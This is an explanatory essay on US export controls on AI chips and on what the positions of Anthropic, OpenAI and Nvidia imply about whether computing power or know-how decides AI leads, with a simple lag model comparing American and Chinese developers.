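# What Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia's Positions on Chip Export Controls Imply About Where AI Leads Come From

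## The chip controls and the companies that argue about them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these chip controls. The bureau said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its armed forces. But the same chips run chatbots and coding assistants, so the controls also affect which companies, and which country, have the best commercial AI.

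American AI companies disagree about the controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked the US government to tighten the controls. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also supported them, though less consistently. Nvidia, which designs most of the restricted chips, opposes them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that Chinese rivals are close behind and that the controls backfire. Each view depends on a belief about what puts one AI developer ahead of another, which may be computing power, know-how (methods, data recipes, engineering skill and experience) or something else.

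### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token, or word fragment, with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question, with the reply computed one token at a time.

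Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. It also needs fast memory, because the model's parameters have to reach the arithmetic units continually. And it needs fast links to other chips, because no single chip can hold or train a large model.

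Training a model takes six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. A model with one trillion parameters, all used for every token, would therefore need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a standard precision, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the practical rate, the training would take about 9,500 years on one H100 and five weeks on a hundred thousand. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed, but developers also use chips for experiments and for practice runs in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results.

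Inference takes less computation per token than training, roughly two operations per parameter, but the total is large because of volume. A popular service answers many millions of people a day, and an AI agent that works for hours on a software task produces far more text than a chatbot answering a question. A developer short of chips therefore has to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

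Compute is the computing power available to a developer. It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how good they are and how long they run. Rented chips count the same as owned ones, so a company that rents 10,000 chips abroad for a month has the same compute as one that runs 10,000 of its own for that month.

### Who buys and who sells

Anthropic sells subscriptions to Claude and charges other businesses for each use of its models. It buys large amounts of compute, much of it from Amazon and Google, which design their own AI chips, and it also uses Nvidia chips. OpenAI sells the same kinds of services, mainly through ChatGPT, and relies heavily on Nvidia chips in data centres that it rents or helps to finance. Neither company releases the weights of its strongest models.

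Nvidia sells chips, servers and networking equipment to nearly every large AI developer, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It designs the chips but outsources their manufacture, mostly to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs). Jensen Huang was out as chief executive for part of November 2026, amid a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November and that its board has set up a committee on national security risks and export compliance.

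Huawei, a maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, is Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. It designs and sells the Ascend line of AI chips, which the Chinese foundry SMIC manufactures.

The main Chinese developers fall into two groups. Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent and Baidu are large internet companies that build models for their own products, and several also rent out compute. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are younger companies devoted to AI models, and they own fewer chips. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and earn money from hosting them or from related services. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed to a shortage because they would have to rent capacity from their rivals.

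### Four things a government can restrict

Chips are the most direct target for export controls. A government can ban the sale of any chip above a certain level of performance, or require a licence for it. The main weakness of such a rule is diversion, in which intermediaries move chips to a forbidden user. There is now considerable evidence that this happens.

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment apply earlier in the supply chain than restrictions on chips, and they take effect more slowly. A country keeps the chips it already has but finds it harder to make new ones at home. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on equipment for making semiconductors. Advocates of chip controls usually want both kinds of restriction, because a ban on selling American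 chips to China would matter much less if China could make good chips in quantity.

Remote access means using chips in another country's data centre over a network, so no chip crosses the Chinese border. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad.

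A government can also restrict the models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A senior administration official blamed the company, saying its "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). This is the government's account, and it concerns Anthropic's conduct over a release more than any theory of how to stay ahead of China. Anthropic had asked for export controls on other firms' chips and now faced them on its own product. Such controls can only work on closed models, because once a developer has published a model's weights, copies are on computers all over the world and no licence rule can recall them.

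### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

The October 2022 rule limited China's access to the best AI chips, and made it harder for the country to build or run supercomputers and to produce cutting-edge chips of its own, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a trade-law notice from the time. For chips, the rule combined a limit on processing performance with a limit on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that kept most of the processing performance but had slower links.

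In October 2023 the bureau closed that route with a package of three rules, according to the National Law Review. They covered chips, chipmaking equipment and additions to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The chip rule dropped the link-speed test and relied on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold was 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,400, which made it weak for training, but its large memory made it rather good for inference.

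In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the bureau published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and it added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

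US policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which amounted to a ban. In July it relented, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials had begun to discourage purchases. They summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

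President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect by having officials review each application for these chips on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Its conditions capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers and required recipients to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

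Few of these sales seem to have gone smoothly. Kok and colleagues reported that Nvidia has confirmed it stopped shipping H200s to China, although it held some US licences. They also cite a Reuters report of 5 November 2026 that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. The number of chips that reach China is therefore a poor measure of American policy alone, because the Chinese government was also holding down purchases for much of this period.

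### What the November 2026 rule forbids

The bureau filed its next major rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The government's own explanation was narrower. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the aim was to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order now requires agencies to use for AI.)

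Until then, renting was legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, attributes this to the bureau's 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export. The new rule narrows this exception. It still regulates the movement of the chip, but makes permission depend on who will use the chip afterwards.

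The central provision in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a country, when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data centre abroad to supply a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm. In US export law "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

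"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. That is less than a hundredth of the 100,000 in the training example. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several networked to operate as one. Under that wording, a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts at unconnected sites. This could help somewhat with inference but would suit a large training run poorly.

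The requirement also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence once it begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable.

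Four further parts of the rule matter here:

- Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Chip foundries and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they handle is not a restricted one. This makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made in third countries.
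- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, are exempt from the data-centre requirement.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, and with it the general control on closed model weights, five months after the government had restricted Anthropic's models.

The rule leaves one large gap, because Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). Even so, it affects a good deal of compute. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute, Kok and colleagues reported. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that a future model could take longer to develop because of reduced access, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company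 might scale back its long-term target for data centres. China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The bills in Congress

An administration can reverse its own rules, as happened with the H20. Several members of Congress want to write some of the controls into law by attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, all of which concern exports to China, and Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

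Senator Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). In practice, this would stop the president from allowing Blackwell sales to China as he did in December 2025 for the H200, which is one generation older. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment and would press allies such as the Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, to adopt limits like the American ones.

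The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. A version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips that can show whether someone has diverted them. Periodic inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location would both count. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could meet it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that nothing was in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

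On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported on 4 December that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence package. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by then. Both chambers must still pass the package, and the president must sign it. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over rented compute, so the November rule would no longer have to work through controls on the movement of chips.

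## What a position on chip sales implies about where leads come from

People on both sides of the dispute over chip controls often treat three questions as one:

- What produced the American lead?
- What could close it?
- What can a government act on?

Someone can support chip controls without believing that AI leads come from chips. American developers might lead because of better methods, and the US government might still restrict chips because it has no good way to restrict methods. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an essay by a forecasting group, argues that AI companies constantly learn each other's methods by using rival models, reading published papers and hiring each other's researchers. It adds that a crackdown severe enough to stop this would make many researchers quit. Chips are easier to restrict because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the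 best ones.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued for export controls before a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) calls access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. This claim concerns what could close the lead and what Washington can control. It supports the conclusion that compute also produced the lead only if American developers had more compute while they were pulling ahead, and if the extra compute, more than better methods or an earlier start, explains their better models. Anthropic also believes that compute produced the lead, and its policy paper *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI. But a person could doubt that explanation and still support the controls.

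### What each side has to believe

The case for controls rests on four premises:

- Compute limits the follower. With more of it, the follower would have better models or could run them for more users.
- Controls leave the follower with less compute than it would otherwise have, even after smuggling and renting.
- Better methods do not make up the loss in time, whether the follower invents them, copies them or benefits from distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).
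- Chips made in China do not make up the loss in time.

Whether chip controls can secure a lasting lead depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. He argued that a temporary American lead at that point might become lasting, because AI systems can help make better AI systems. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement of the controls stays mediocre, and by the late 2030s if it improves. The group concedes that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes only in the 2030s. Someone who expects slow progress in AI could therefore agree with everything the group says about chips and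 still think the controls cover the wrong years.

An opponent of the controls needs only one of the four premises to be false. Jensen Huang disputed most of them in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. He said that China has plenty of chips and so much energy that it can make up for slower chips by using more of them. He also said that most advances in AI came from algorithms, that China has half of the world's AI researchers, and that the controls had accelerated its chip industry. Some people who don't sell chips make similar arguments. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary on the Chinese developer from the think tank Brookings, argued that Chinese engineers were learning to use compute more efficiently because chips were scarce, so the controls might be speeding up the progress they were meant to slow. Amodei rejected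 this explanation of DeepSeek's success, arguing that the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals.

The other way to oppose the controls is to accept all four premises but argue that the controls do more harm than good. Even someone who thinks compute is decisive can take this position. Huang told Patel that the United States should always be first and have more compute. But he objected to giving up the world's second-largest computing market, which he said would let Chinese chipmakers grow and lead developers to tune their models for Chinese chips. Another opponent might want China to depend on American chips so that Washington has something to withhold later. Chhabra answers that this dependence would last only until China could make everything itself.

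The claim that export controls backfire by strengthening Chinese chipmakers also fits best with a belief that compute is important. If compute mattered little, a strong Chinese chip industry would threaten Nvidia's sales but not the American lead in models.

Someone can support chip controls without welcoming a race. The AI Futures Project says it would be happiest with an international framework for developing AI responsibly, but it recommends strict enforcement of chip controls to people who care about the race.

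### Effective compute and the lag

Chips and methods can be compared by how much compute each provides or replaces. Amodei calls an improvement in method a "compute multiplier" if it gives the same result as, say, doubling the compute. He wrote that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find one of about 2, and very occasionally find one of about 10. Multipliers compound, so three of 1.2 and one of 2 give a developer the same result as about 3.5 times the compute.

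Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it:

E = C × A

Here C is physical compute and A is efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers can match last year's model with a quarter of the training compute, A has risen fourfold.

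The lag is the time a follower needs to match what the leader has already shown. If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then after t months it is the starting amount multiplied by g to the power t/12. Setting that equal to the leader's present effective compute and solving for t gives the lag in months:

lag = 12 × ln(E leader / E follower) / ln(g)

Suppose the leader has 11 times the follower's compute and their methods are equally good. Anthropic cites 11 times as an estimate of the American AI sector's compute relative to China's if controls tighten. Suppose also that methods improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025. If the follower's compute is fixed, g is 4 and the lag is 12 × ln(11) / ln(4), or about 21 months. If its compute also grows fourfold a year, g is 16 and the lag is about 10 months. The table adds three variations.

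| Follower's position | Gap in effective compute | Lag with fixed compute (g = 4) | Lag with compute growing fourfold a year (g = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the compute, equal methods | 2 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| One eleventh of the compute, methods twice as efficient | 5.5 times | 15 months | 7 months |
| One eleventh of the compute, equal methods | 11 times | 21 months | 10 months |
| One eleventh of the compute, methods half as efficient | 22 times | 27 months | 13 months |

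Halving the follower's compute adds the same number of months whatever the gap was before, six in the fixed case and three in the growing one. Controls can therefore lengthen a lead that compute did not create. In the growing case, if two developers have equal compute, growing fourfold a year, but the leader's methods are twice as efficient, the follower is three months behind, entirely because of know-how. Controls that then halve the follower's compute would double the lag to six months.

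Controls can also slow the growth of the follower's compute. *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, Anthropic's response to the AI Diffusion Rule, argued that American chips would keep improving while China's progress slowed, so that by 2027 training on older chips could cost ten times as much as training on the best ones. In the example, if the follower's compute stops growing, the lag increases by about ten months, which is as much as the whole elevenfold gap adds when compute is growing.

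All of these figures depend on how fast methods improve. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected include 2.5 times a year at the largest scale, which would put the lag in the fixed case at 31 months, and 10 times a year, which would put it at 12.5 months.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula gives the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, though the leader will have advanced further by then. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calls this time the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Most published figures give the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. The two gaps are equal only when both sides grow at the same rate. If the leader's effective compute grows sixteenfold a year and the follower's fourfold, the leader passed the follower's present level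 10 months ago, but the follower will need 21 months to reach the leader's. A year later, the forward-looking gap will be 33 months.

Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to only about a fivefold gap in effective compute. The best Chinese developers may have had more than an eleventh of their rivals' compute, or copying may have made up some of the difference.

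#### Methods that need scale

Multiplying C by A assumes that a better method helps a small developer as much as a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls this scale-invariant progress and notes that progress may instead be scale-dependent, with larger gains for developers who use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found evidence of scale dependence in language models, where the advantage of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones, over an older design grew with training compute.

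Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, C) × C, so better methods stop helping once efficiency (A) exceeds compute (C). If the follower has 1 unit of compute, the leader has 11, and both have an efficiency of 11, the follower's capability is 1 and the leader's is 121. With fixed compute, the follower never catches up, however good its methods become. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it needs 21 months to reach 121, twice the lag that the simple formula gives.

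That version may be too pessimistic about followers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. A developer facing a long shortage has reason to look for methods that work well with little compute.

#### Compute spent on finding methods

The formula also treats methods as independent of compute, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. A control that reduces C can therefore also slow the growth of A, and the formula would then understate the control's effect. It is also harder to tell what produced the lead, because some of the leader's know-how may have come from earlier compute.

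#### Learning from the leader

A constant growth factor doesn't show how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing a fixed share of the remaining capability gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower absorbs less each month as the gap shrinks. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan derived the 81% from lags in an AI Futures Project scenario rather than measuring it. The example still shows that a follower can be close behind the leader even if its own research is slow.

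*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, points to another possible advantage for followers. Methods may improve faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at reaching new ones, and effective compute does not distinguish between the two.

#### Which compute to count

A country's total compute can be a poor guide to its lead, because individual companies train the models. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had five times China's compute but expected China to lag by only three to six months. In its scenario, China concentrates 10% of the world's AI compute in one project, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. The American project therefore has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, which is a lead of two to three months under the formula with g = 16. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that controls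 affect a whole ecosystem more easily than any single training run. A country short of chips can still gather enough to train one impressive model while most of its companies go without.

### A Chinese lab with unlimited chips

If a good Chinese lab could have as many Nvidia chips as it wanted, power would probably not hold it back. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure, according to Chhabra. But even if everything went well, the lab would still need months to install the chips, make its software run reliably across perhaps a hundred thousand of them, test its methods at the new scale and complete a training run.

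Chhabra told the senators that, of energy, talent and compute, China meaningfully lags only in compute, which implies that selling it chips would close most of the gap. Similarly, in Gan's model, a follower with the leader's compute would take 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that had stopped advancing. The chips should change less if Huang is right that Chinese developers already have enough compute to build the kind of models that worry Washington.

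Some lag might remain even once the chips were running well, and its size would be a rough measure of missing know-how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the best models do not always come from the largest training runs, and says that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, were probably inefficient for their size.

If the lab did catch up, that would show that chips can close a lead, but not that chips had produced it. A lab whose methods are half as efficient can reach the same effective compute with twice as many chips, so a large enough supply would make up for its weaker methods.

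### A Chinese lab with an American lab's notes

Suppose the Chinese lab has an eleventh of a leading American lab's compute, and its methods are half as efficient. If it got the American lab's code and training notes but no more chips, using the notes would raise its efficiency to the American level, and in the growing case its lag would fall from 13 months to 10. But if methods improve fourfold a year, after six months the notes would describe methods half as efficient as the latest ones. The notes might also be less useful to a small developer, if the methods in them work best on very large runs.

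Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about copying in general. A developer that instantly understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the rival moved further ahead. Large developers also copy small ones, especially those that publish their models, so copying often leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Distillation looks more one-sided, and Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

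In some cases, knowledge helped followers much more. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers produced their own reasoning models within months, Epoch AI reports, sometimes with several times less training compute. Amodei attributed the second case to the method being new. He argued that spending on that stage of training was still small, so several companies could afford to make large gains, and he expected this to end as spending grew. If he is right, knowledge of a method is most valuable just after a breakthrough, then becomes less valuable relative to chips. Frequent breakthroughs would give a follower with good information many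 chances to catch up.

A stolen model would be more useful than the notes, because the lab could skip training. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to Amodei's forecast, saying that China and several others could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. One reply was that a thief would probably lack the inference compute to compete. With an eleventh of the leader's inference compute, the lab could run about an eleventh as many copies. That might be plenty for finding flaws in one important piece of software, but it would be a serious handicap in serving a large market or automating research on the leader's scale.

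## Anthropic's argument that computing power decides the lead

Anthropic has argued for chip controls in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Senate testimony by Tarun Chhabra and in its policy paper *2028*. It has asked Washington for much the same restrictions each time, but its reasoning has changed. In January 2025 Amodei mainly argued that cheaper training did not make chips less important. By May 2026 Anthropic was also arguing that compute produces know-how, so even a lead in methods would partly result from a lead in chips.

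### Why cheaper training did not weaken the case

Amodei published his essay on DeepSeek shortly after the company released R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model R1 is built on, cost about $6 million. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Amodei argued that a cheap Chinese model was no reason to lift the export controls.

Amodei began with the scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better at a wide range of tasks as developers train them with more compute. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods shift this whole curve by lowering the cost of each level of performance. A compute multiplier of 2 halves the cost, so the developer reaches 40% for $5 million, or 60% for $50 million.

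His guess that this shift now amounts to about fourfold a year updated the estimate of 1.68 that his team published in 2020. He noted that the older figure left out engineering efficiency and better hardware. The new one seems to include them, so some of the apparent improvement in know-how may come from better chips.

The argument then depends on what developers do with the savings. Amodei said they spend all of the savings on smarter models because those models are so valuable. Suppose one developer has $100 million for training, another has $10 million, and both learn a method that doubles efficiency. They can now do training that used to cost $200 million and $20 million. Both get better models, but the first can still do ten times as much training as the second.

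By this reasoning, chip controls can protect a relative lead, but they can't permanently keep a follower from reaching a fixed level of capability. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model that costs $100 million today will cost about $6 million in two years. A government worried about a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, can use chip controls to delay a follower's progress toward it, but the delay gets shorter as methods improve.

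Amodei also denied that V3 was a breakthrough. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its 2024 model, 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for a few tens of millions of dollars. He reasoned that, at the usual rate of decline in costs, a model of the same quality should by then cost a third to a quarter as much to train. V3 was worse by perhaps a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a cost of about one-eighth would have been normal. He judged V3 close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

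Amodei concedes a good deal about Chinese know-how when he places V3 on the normal trend or slightly below it. He praised DeepSeek's "genuine and impressive innovations" in engineering and expected both American and Chinese labs to adopt them soon. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* thought he had left out the most important innovation, a version of R1 called R1-Zero, and wondered whether the big labs already knew how to make such a model.

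If the methods were nearly equal, compute has to explain most of the 7-to-10-month lead. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which reportedly had 50,000. The lag formula converts that gap into a lead of 6 to 10 months if compute is fixed, but only 3 to 5 months if compute grows fourfold a year. His figures are therefore consistent with chips explaining almost all of the lead or only half of it.

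### Millions of chips

Although a follower could do well at the time with tens of thousands of chips, Amodei's case for controls was about the next stage, very powerful AI that he expected to need millions. If China could get that many, he wrote, the world would be "bipolar", and both countries would have what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacentre, meaning a vast number of copies of a highly capable model working at once. He doubted the two would stay balanced, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have such models.

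The high threshold helps Amodei explain why DeepSeek's chips did not show that the controls had failed. He never expected the controls to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. DeepSeek's chips were worth about $1 billion. A buyer can hide a purchase of that size, but hiding $10 billion is hard and hiding $100 billion is harder. At the same price per chip, a million chips would cost $20 billion. The controls could therefore let many chips through and still do what he wanted.

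But by Amodei's own account of progress, the number of chips needed should fall over time. If the first such model needs two million chips, a model of the same ability will need about 500,000 a year later and 125,000 after two years, which is only two and a half times DeepSeek's reported stock. Controls that stop millions of chips but not hundreds of thousands would then preserve the lead for about two years. Amodei did call the lead temporary, and he claimed only that it could become lasting if AI systems helped to make better AI systems.

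He was much more confident about the controls, calling them "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". But Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, attributed the compute shortage at Chinese labs to both export controls and limited capital, especially among start-ups. Anthropic conceded the following month that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for the compute they would need. Some of the American advantage in compute would therefore exist without controls, though a large state-backed buyer could presumably close the financial gap faster than a start-up.

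### What China lacks, according to Chhabra

In his December 2025 testimony, Chhabra divided the competition into three parts: building the most capable models, spreading a country's AI abroad, and adopting it at home. His claim that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" is about the first part.

He gave China the advantage almost everywhere else. Its electricity grid keeps 80% to 100% more capacity than it needs, compared with about 15% for a typical American regional grid. China produces far more science and engineering graduates, and because it trains most of its researchers at home, disruptions to migration threaten it less. Its manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and it can build over 200 times as many ships. But in chips, Chhabra said, the best American designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and manufacturers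 probably produced a hundred times as many.

This comparison leaves out methods. Chhabra named energy, talent and compute as the resources that matter, and he mentioned know-how mainly as something Chinese labs take from American ones. He said they use distillation to extract trade secrets and make up for their lack of compute. But if American trade secrets are worth taking, Chinese labs are behind in know-how as well. Chhabra could answer that a lab with enough chips would have found the same methods itself, but he did not argue for this.

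One piece of Chhabra's evidence has the same problem. Xi Jinping said in April 2025 that China was short of "basic theory and key core technologies", and Chhabra took this as an admission about chips and the machines that make them. Those machines are certainly a core technology, but basic theory sounds more like know-how.

Chhabra's main claim, that chips are the most significant "controllable" factor, does not depend on any of this. He considered chipmaking equipment an even more durable source of leverage. A buyer can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a country making its own needs a full set of tools, which is exceptionally hard to build from scratch. He also asked the administration not to allow sales of H200-class chips, which President Trump approved that same month.

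Chhabra said the important question was where the United States would be without the controls, not whether they had been perfect. That is the right comparison, but making it requires estimating how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought and what they would have done with them.

### A lead of one to two years

*2028* contains Anthropic's most specific forecast. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "several months" at least, and said it might be possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. This would require the government to close the loopholes in the chip controls and stop Chinese labs from distilling American models. In the scenario where it does both, an American lab releases a model in 2028 that no Chinese developer can match until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, even though China still makes few good chips.

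The paper's estimate of an elevenfold advantage in compute comes from a study that Anthropic does not name in the text. The estimate also assumes tighter controls and is not a measurement of the gap in 2026.

If both countries' effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, an elevenfold gap in compute is too small to give a lead of one to two years by itself. A 12-month lead requires a sixteenfold gap in effective compute and a 24-month lead a 256-fold one, so American developers would also need methods about 1.5 times as efficient for the shorter lead and 23 times as efficient for the longer one. If Chinese compute stopped growing, however, the elevenfold gap alone would give a 21-month lead. The top of Anthropic's range therefore depends more on how slowly Chinese compute grows after the loopholes close than on the size of the gap.

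Anthropic gives three reasons why Chinese models are not further behind: talented researchers, loopholes in the controls, and distillation. Tighter rules would address the loopholes and distillation but not the talent, which *2028* calls "world-class". If talent is the main reason, a government could follow all of Anthropic's advice and still see the lead grow by only a few months.

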